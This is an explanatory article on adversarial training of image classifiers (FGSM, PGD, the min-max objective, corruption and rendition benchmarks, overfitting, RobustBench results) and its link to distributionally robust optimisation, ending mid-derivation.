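# Adversarial training as a route to out-of-distribution robustness

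## What do adversarial training and out-of-distribution robustness mean?

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models on deliberately difficult inputs. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the permitted change to an input that most raises the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed input. Researchers developed the method to protect image classifiers from attackers who tamper with pictures. Out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data without any attacker, for instance when a camera is out of focus or when a model that has only seen photographs has to recognise a drawing. Several groups have since reported that some forms of adversarial training also improve out-of-distribution robustness. Most of their evidence comes from image classification.

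### Classifiers, loss and the same-distribution assumption

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values, a list of numbers x, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". To do this, it uses its weights θ to compute a probability for every label. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the model's prediction for x is from the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

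Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) point out that it rests on the principle that the training examples come independently from the same distribution as the examples the model will be used on. A distribution here is the set of probabilities with which different images and labels occur.

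Testing relies on the same assumption. Researchers measure a model's error rate on a finite test set to estimate its error rate on new examples from the same distribution, which they can't measure directly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) observes that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning works this way. The estimate is reasonable as long as future data resembles the test set, but a good score doesn't guarantee good performance on images from elsewhere. The score may even hide a weakness. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which tend to appear in photographs with green pasture, so a model can predict "cow" mainly from the grass. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, their cows stand on grass too, and the model can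 score well despite relying on this shortcut.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that networks with excellent test results fail right next to the images they classify correctly. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

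‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, m is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps every pixel value valid. An approximate search succeeded on every sample tried, for every network studied, with changes that are hard to see. AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after such changes. These inputs are adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a particular model gets them wrong.

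Adversarial changes cause errors that ordinary sensitivity to noise does not explain. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Many of the adversarial examples also caused errors in networks that had a different design or had trained on entirely separate images.

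A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much cheaper recipe. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products. Now change every pixel value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With n pixel values and an average weight of size w, the score moves by εwn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If ε is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01 (a weight picked only for illustration), each value contributes 0.00007 and the total shift is about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear functions, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick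 to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with each pixel value, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to notice.

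Both teams tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues got the test error of a small digit classifier below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using only weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), but only when they altered the outputs of the network's layers as well as the images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its altered copy, and recomputed the alterations as the model changed. Error fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on adversarial digits and from 0.94% to 0.84% on ordinary test digits. The second gain is small, and it is weak evidence about unfamiliar data because the test digits came from the same distribution as the training digits. But it was an early sign that adversarial training could also improve accuracy on unaltered inputs.

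### Three kinds of accuracy

The panda photograph can illustrate the differences between three measurements that people often conflate under the word "robustness". Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues define them similarly in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*.

Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered test data from the training distribution, such as a photograph of a panda held back from training. Adversarial accuracy is its accuracy after an attacker alters those test images. The attacker uses the classifier's own gradients to compute a change of at most ε per pixel value, so the change differs between classifiers. A weak attack makes any classifier look more robust than it is. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images from outside the training distribution, such as a pencil sketch of a panda or the original photograph with artificial fog, which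 a program adds without reference to any classifier.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference between fog and attack in terms of averages and minima. For a collection C of ready-made corruptions, they define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

which is the chance of a correct answer averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst result that any small, tailor-made change can produce. Nothing in the two definitions forces the quantities to rise together. A model can hold up against tiny hostile changes and fail in fog, or the reverse.

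### What the benchmarks contain

The benchmarks are based on two training sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C consist of degraded copies of the original test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 common corruptions: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital defects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. The objects, poses and backgrounds stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark only measures robustness to unforeseen corruptions if the model hasn't been trained on them.

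CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 were designed to match the original test sets as closely as possible. Recht and colleagues used the original image sources and selection procedures to gather 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy still dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to slightly harder images. But Engstrom and others later estimated the ImageNet drop at less than 3.6 points, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

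ObjectNet changes how objects are shown. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it as a set of crowd-sourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, object rotation and viewpoint.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, misclassifies. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, deleted every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the deletion and 80 went into the final set. People classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, whereas DenseNet-121, a network that played no part in the filtering, classifies about 2% correctly. The name "natural adversarial examples" can be confusing, because nobody altered these photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore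 a form of out-of-distribution accuracy, though the selection makes the test unusually hard.

The remaining benchmarks change how a picture depicts its object. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's makers had told their annotators to reject such pictures, so the training data should contain few of them. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The sketches, which lack colour and most texture, came from image searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name.

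Stylized-ImageNet keeps the shapes in ImageNet pictures but replaces their textures with the style of an unrelated image. This matters because networks can rely on texture more than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) show that ResNet-50 classifies a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an Indian elephant. They trained networks on Stylized-ImageNet to make them rely more on shape, whereas Herrmann and colleagues use it as a test. A score on it measures out-of-distribution robustness only if the model has not trained on it.

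### Mean corruption error

Most of these benchmarks report plain accuracy. ImageNet-C has its own measure, the mean corruption error or mCE, because some corruptions hide objects far more than others do. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for difficulty by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet. Write E(s,c) for the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Then

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c$$

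Here is the calculation for two corruptions in place of 15, with invented error rates in per cent at severities 1 to 5.

| Corruption | Model's errors | Sum | AlexNet's errors | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 35, 40, 46, 55, 64 | 240 | 65, 75, 80, 88, 92 | 400 | 60% |
| Brightness | 34, 36, 39, 43, 48 | 200 | 45, 46, 49, 53, 57 | 250 | 80% |

The mCE is the average of 60% and 80%, which is 70%. This score measures the model's errors relative to AlexNet's, not the share of images it misclassifies. The model misclassifies 48% of images in fog and 40% under changed brightness, or 44% overall. Its corruption error is higher for brightness, even though it makes fewer mistakes there, because AlexNet's error rate falls even more between fog and brightness. A lower mCE is better, and a score above 100% means that a model does worse than AlexNet.

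Researchers average the raw error rates on CIFAR-10-C but divide by AlexNet's error rates on ImageNet-C, a convention that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues state in *AugMix* (2019). Papers often call both results mCE. Calian and colleagues report 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C, which means that about 8 corrupted images in 100 get the wrong label. Herrmann and colleagues report 41.42 on ImageNet-C, which means about 41% of AlexNet's error rate. The two figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of images and the second is a ratio between two models' error rates. Choosing among ten classes is also much easier than choosing among a thousand. Even comparisons within ImageNet-C need some care, because research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines, as noted in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which reports the average error alongside the mCE.

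A model's mCE can also fall because the model has become more accurate overall. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its clean error is also far lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a relative version, which first subtracts each model's clean error and so measures how much corruption raises its error. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

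### The claim and why it is surprising

The perturbation set is the collection of changes that the search may make to an input. The claim to test is that, with a well-chosen perturbation set, training on the worst change in the set makes a model more accurate under shifts that nobody specified in advance. Calian and colleagues pass each picture through an image-processing network and let the search adjust that network's weights. Herrmann and colleagues let the search alter the picture at several spatial scales at once. Neither team trains on the benchmark's foggy images or sketches, and both report better results on such tests.

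There were good reasons to doubt that adversarial training would improve out-of-distribution robustness. People who add altered images to training data normally choose alterations that they expect to meet later, such as shifted or mirrored pictures. Adversarial training uses inputs that, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged, are "unlikely to occur naturally". Training with changes of at most a few brightness levels per pixel protects, at best, against images very close to the training photographs, and a pencil sketch of a panda is far from any of them. The *AugMix* paper also cites experiments in which networks trained on realistic damage memorised the particular blur or distortion and failed on others. If training on one blur does not prepare a network for another, it is hard to see why training on patterns that no camera produces would help. The same paper reports that adversarial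 training takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training and substantially reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found a hint in the other direction. They tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence against small pixel attacks that other researchers had already broken, on short sequences in which a picture gradually shifts, brightens or blurs. A network with this defence changed its answer between neighbouring frames 41% less often than one without it. This measures only consistency, however, so a network that gave the same wrong answer in every frame would get a perfect score.

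## How are worst-case perturbations computed and used in training?

Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues mixed adversarial examples into ordinary training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaced the mixture with a single optimisation problem, and most later work on adversarial training starts from this formulation.

### The min-max objective

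Mądry and colleagues begin by fixing the perturbation set S. They use norm-bounded perturbations, which are pixel changes whose size stays within a radius ε. Size can mean different things here. The l∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which it moves any single pixel value, so an l∞ radius of 8/255 lets every value in the picture move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A limit on the l2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues wrote as ‖r‖₂, allows a large change to a few pixels as long as the rest barely move. Once S is fixed, the objective is

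$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this expression, L(θ, x+δ, y) is the model's loss on an image x with label y after a change δ. The inner maximisation searches for the change in S that makes this loss as large as possible while the weights θ stay fixed, which amounts to attacking the current model. The expectation 𝔼 averages these worst-case losses over images and labels from the training distribution 𝒟, which in practice means over the training examples. The outer minimisation looks for weights that make this average small. If S contained only δ = 0, the expression would reduce to ordinary training.

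If the objective were very small, hardly any image from 𝒟 would have a permitted change that fools the model, whichever attack was used to find one. But this guarantee covers only the changes that S contains. Mądry and colleagues chose the l∞ set as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and they suggested better notions of visual similarity as a direction for future research. The methods of Calian et al. and Herrmann et al. still search for a worst case but use a different S. Theorists connect the maximum with distribution shift by reading it as a worst case over nearby distributions of images.

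### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the least computationally demanding way to approximate the inner maximisation. It takes a single step of size ε, which finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear in the pixels. If the loss curves, the step can overshoot, because the loss may rise over the first few brightness levels and then fall.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

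$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the result to the perturbation set around the original image. For the l∞ norm, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. The search usually starts from a random point in the set. PGD as used here increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name comes from the equivalent problem of descending the negative loss.

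A classifier with two input values illustrates the procedure. Its weights are w = (2, −1), so its score is 2x₁ − x₂, and it answers +1 when the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The input is (0.5, 0.2) with the correct label +1, the l∞ radius is 0.1 and the step size is 0.06. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which grows as the score falls. The score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the loss gradient has the signs (−, +) everywhere. To keep the arithmetic simple, the search starts at the original input.

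| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.371 |
| After the first step | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.430 |
| Second step, before clipping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.497 |
| Second step, after clipping | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.474 |

The second step moves both values 0.12 from their starting points, which exceeds the radius of 0.1, so the projection moves them back to 0.40 and 0.30. A third step would end at the same place. The search has lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.5. No larger drop is possible, because the maximum is the radius times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The classification is still correct, and changing it would take a radius above about 0.27. FGSM would have found the same point with one step of 0.1, but only because this classifier is linear.

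### The training loop

With PGD as the inner search, adversarial training repeats the following steps.

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Add a random change from the perturbation set to each image.
3. Keep the weights fixed, compute the loss on the altered images, and compute its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
4. Move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the permitted range around the original and to the range of valid pixel values.
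5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken k steps.
6. Keep the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower the loss.
7. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

Step 7 matters because a perturbation that fools the model with its current weights may be harmless after a few hundred updates. The search therefore starts again each time an image is reused in training.

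In the two-value example, step 6 changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.89) if the learning rate, which scales each update, is 1. The lowest score the search can then reach within the radius is about 0.59, up from 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues use seven steps (k = 7) of 2 brightness levels each and a radius of 8. The steps can cover 14 levels in total, nearly the full 16-level width of the permitted range, so the random starting point restricts the search very little.

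### Why the update works, and when it might not

Step 6 treats the altered images as ordinary data. This is odd, since the worst perturbation depends on the weights and may change when they do. The update does not account for this.

The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, the maximum of L(θ, x+δ, y) over all δ in S. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

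$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. In the two-value classifier, this is because the worst input is at a corner of the permitted square, and the corner depends only on the signs of the two weights. A tiny change to the weights 2 and −1 doesn't change their signs, so the worst input stays the same, and treating it as fixed when computing the update introduces no error.

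The theorem requires a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights exists everywhere and changes continuously. Many image networks violate this condition because they contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. Both put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in practice because training will almost never land exactly on a kink.

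The theorem also needs the true maximum, but PGD may stop at a lower peak. Mądry and colleagues reply that such a peak is still the highest point of some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against the perturbations in that region. That is reasonable when the search has found a real adversarial example, but a bad search can produce a zero gradient, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example. A network with one weight θ outputs max(θx, 0), and the correct output at x = 0 is 0. The search may pick any x between −1 and 1, and θ is currently 1. The squared loss is largest at x = 1, where it is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. For any x below zero, however, the output, the loss and all gradients are zero, so a search that starts there stays there and the weight doesn't change, even though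 the worst-case loss is still 1. Random starting points help, since half of them lie above zero.

A less obvious difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for worst. The appendix to Mądry and colleagues' paper claims that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Latorre and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is wrong and that such an update can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the loss gradients with respect to two of the weights are (1, 2) at one perturbation and (1, −2) at the other. A small step of size η against (1, 2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5η but raises it at the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would lower both losses. Latorre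 and colleagues therefore propose computing several adversarial examples per image and combining their gradients.

It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the search is inexact, but notes that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. The case for the method is therefore mostly empirical, and the theorem explains why it should work when its assumptions hold.

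### How good is the search?

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a neural network's loss can have many peaks within the perturbation set, so PGD might easily settle on a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five example images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses lay close together, with no extreme values, for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

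Pairs of perturbations lay about as far apart as two random points in the set, and the loss dipped along the straight line between them. So there seem to be many separate peaks of nearly the same height, and it makes little difference to the loss which one the search reaches. This makes the inner maximisation easier, but it complicates the argument from Danskin's theorem, because many distant perturbations with nearly equal losses are close to the tied case, in which a single gradient can be misleading.

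Restarting the same method 100,000 times also can't rule out a much higher peak that gradients rarely lead to. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture only that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better than PGD. Later testing supports this conjecture. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with a fixed combination of four strong attacks called AutoAttack, their CIFAR-10 model scores 44.04%, close to the 45.8% in their own paper. Many other defences failed such testing, and four from 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on the same leaderboard.

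### The original results

Mądry and colleagues mainly tested their networks against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. They trained a small network on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, using a radius of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. With ordinary training, the same network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly and 6.4% under FGSM.

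CIFAR-10 was much harder. These are the results for their larger network at a radius of 8, as percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

In 2017 an accuracy of 45.8% against such an attack was a large advance, though the paper that reported it called the result "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy on unaltered images also fell by about eight points, a loss that later methods try to reduce.

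The MNIST network adapted closely to its perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those 3 had a single non-zero weight. The layer only rescaled the image and set everything below a threshold to zero, so changing a black background pixel by up to 0.3 had no effect on the rest of the network. This is an excellent defence against small changes to individual pixels in a black-and-white image, but there is no obvious reason why it should help with a rotated digit. The network's accuracy also drops sharply soon after the attacker's radius exceeds the 0.3 used in training.

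### Cost and cheaper variants

An ordinary weight update needs one forward pass through the network, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A search with k steps adds about k more of each. Training with seven steps therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with 40 steps about 41 times as much. On ImageNet, where even ordinary training takes a lot of computation, researchers often use a shorter search. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet models trained with three PGD steps at a radius of 4/255.

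Free adversarial training, from the 2019 paper *Adversarial Training for Free!*, saves computation by getting the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from a single backward pass, so it can update the perturbation and the network at the same time. It trains on each batch several times in a row to let the perturbation grow, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. Because the weights change during the search for a perturbation, the method no longer solves the inner maximisation for one fixed model.

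Fast adversarial training, from *Fast is better than free* (2020), returns to FGSM but starts the search from a random point in the perturbation set. Because the search takes only one step, the method needs about twice the computation of ordinary training.

Free and fast training both produce fairly robust models at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. On RobustBench, free training reaches 41.47% robust accuracy, about two and a half points below Mądry and colleagues' model with the same type of network. Fast training reaches 43.21% with a smaller network. These are single published models with different training settings, so the gaps are only a rough measure of how much robustness the shortcuts lose.

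### Catastrophic overfitting

In the CIFAR-10 table, the network trained on FGSM examples classifies them more accurately (95.1%) than unaltered images (90.3%), yet it gets nothing right under a seven-step attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very narrow range of perturbations, and the network overfits to them. Each perturbation depends on the correct label, so it can even reveal the label. The network has learned to handle the one point that a single full-length step reaches, but it is still as vulnerable as before to the rest of the perturbation set.

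During one-step training, a model's robustness to multi-step attacks can suddenly collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss because accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or even improves, so models trained this way need to be tested with a multi-step attack.

Starting from a random point makes the collapse less likely, but it returns at larger radii. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares free training with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, using the same network and measuring accuracy under AutoAttack. At a radius of 8/255, free training reaches 40.23% and PGD training 46.95%. At 12/255, they reach 28.04% and 33.30%. At 16/255, free training falls to 0.00%, while PGD training reaches 22.29%.

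On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, the same work tests N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds more random noise before its step. N-FGSM stays within about one point of PGD training up to a radius of 16/255, where they score 10.30% and 10.93% respectively. At 32/255, N-FGSM also falls to zero, while PGD training scores 4.13%. Adding a penalty called AAER raises N-FGSM to 3.46%. One-step training can therefore come close to PGD training, but the radius at which it fails varies by method and is hard to predict.

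### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting. After enough passes through the data, a network's adversarial accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then declines on test images. The simplest remedy is to stop training early. A common procedure, described by Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40 PGD steps after each pass through the data, and keep the version of the network that does best on them.

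Stopping training at the right time helps a good deal. An early-stopped model from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) scores 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly more than the 53.08% of TRADES, which redesigned the loss to balance accuracy on clean and altered images. However, the TRADES network is smaller.

More training data helps too. Wu and colleagues first trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, only on CIFAR-10's images. Its accuracy was 56.85% against a 40-step PGD attack. When they drew 90% of the training images from a pool of 50 million generated by a diffusion model, accuracy under attack rose to 73.77%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. With this much data, they did not use early stopping, and their networks kept improving over thousands of further training passes.

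### The need for larger networks

An adversarially robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary classifier, because it has to put the entire perturbation set around each training image on the right side, not just the image itself. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks gave the same answer for every digit under PGD training, even though ordinary training made the same networks accurate. On CIFAR-10, making the network's layers ten times wider raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%.

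Robustness keeps improving with size in much bigger models, but the effect is hard to separate from that of longer training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a base-sized transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000. For a fixed amount of compute, the larger network may not always be the better choice.

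### Adversarial accuracy today

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, the leading RobustBench model has an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and used 300 million synthetic images in training. Wu and colleagues report 74.97%, but they measured it themselves and the leaderboard does not include it. The best adversarial accuracy has risen by about 30 points since 2017, but even the best models still fail on about a quarter of test images under this attack.

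The leaderboard also lists a model with a nominally higher score. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an existing robust network, and the resulting model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to this extra component reduces the score to 73.10%. RobustBench records a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

This is a reason to be careful with the ImageNet figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed RobustBench's 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models, which are tested against attacks with a radius of 4/255. The best, a MeanSparse model, has an adversarial accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. If an adapted attack lowers its adversarial accuracy about as much as it did for the CIFAR models, the true figure is nearer 60%. Adversarial accuracy averages 46.69% across all 30 models, and their clean accuracy is on average 8.5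 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same architecture.

Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024 and that 29 of the 30 ImageNet models used no additional training data. Much more data seems to make a large difference. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with l∞ perturbations, for a one-billion-parameter model trained on one billion images. The same model beat the previous best l∞-trained models by about 14 points against l2 attacks, which were not used in its training.

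## Why might training against small perturbations help on a different distribution?

Mądry and colleagues' objective perturbs each image separately, whereas distribution shift concerns whole populations of images, such as all the photographs a camera takes in winter. Distributionally robust optimisation connects the two, because slightly perturbing every image in a population produces a new population.

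### Guarding against a set of distributions

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on one distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over a whole set 𝒫 of distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The symbol "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one. A model with a low score here does well on every distribution in 𝒫, including those nobody has collected data from.

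The guarantee's usefulness depends on which distributions 𝒫 contains. Some versions of the theory let P change only how often existing images occur. Night photographs might then make up half of the data instead of a twentieth, but no new kind of image can appear. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead lets 𝒫 contain every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the training distribution, so P can include new images.

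### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. Suppose we describe each photograph only by its brightness, a number between 0 and 1. Half of the training photographs have brightness 0.2 and half have 0.6. In the new distribution, half have brightness 0.3 and half have 0.9. There are two simple plans for moving probability to turn the training distribution into the new one.

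| Plan | Moves | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 → 0.3 and 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 → 0.9 and 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Plan A has the shorter average move, and mixing the two plans doesn't shorten it, so the Wasserstein distance based on average distance moved is 0.2. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, written W∞, counts only the longest move in the plan, and here it is 0.3. Sinha and colleagues treat pictures with different labels as infinitely far apart, so a picture labelled "panda" can only move to another picture with that label.

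### From perturbed images to perturbed distributions

With W∞, adversarial training turns out to be a case of distributionally robust optimisation. Write 𝒟 for the training distribution, as before. Then

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,\mathcal{D})\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is Mądry and colleagues' objective for a norm-bounded perturbation set. To see why the two sides are equal, take any distribution P within distance ε. Some plan produces P by moving each image at most ε, and no image can have a higher loss than at its worst perturbation, so the left side can't exceed the right. Conversely, moving every image to its worst perturbation produces a distribution within distance ε, so the left side is at least as large as the right.

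Training a model this way with ε = 0.1 would prepare it for photographs of brightness 0.3 and 0.7, because each training photograph can be shifted to one of those values. It would give no guarantee for photographs of brightness 0.3 and 0.9.

W∞ is a strict measure of a shift because it depends only on the image that moves farthest. If a camera badly fogs 1% of pictures and leaves the rest untouched, W∞ is large even though the average distance is small. A limit on the average distance would cover this case, since a few images could move far while the others stay in place. It would also make the search for perturbations harder, because the limit would apply to all the images together instead of to each one separately.

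### Putting a price on movement

Sinha and colleagues avoid the shared budget by charging for movement instead of limiting it. Their search looks for the distribution with the highest average loss after subtracting γ times the transport cost:

$$\sup_P\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,x,y)]-\gamma W_c(P,\mathcal{D})\Big\}=\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,y_0)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_x\big\{L(\theta,x,y_0)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}\Big]$$

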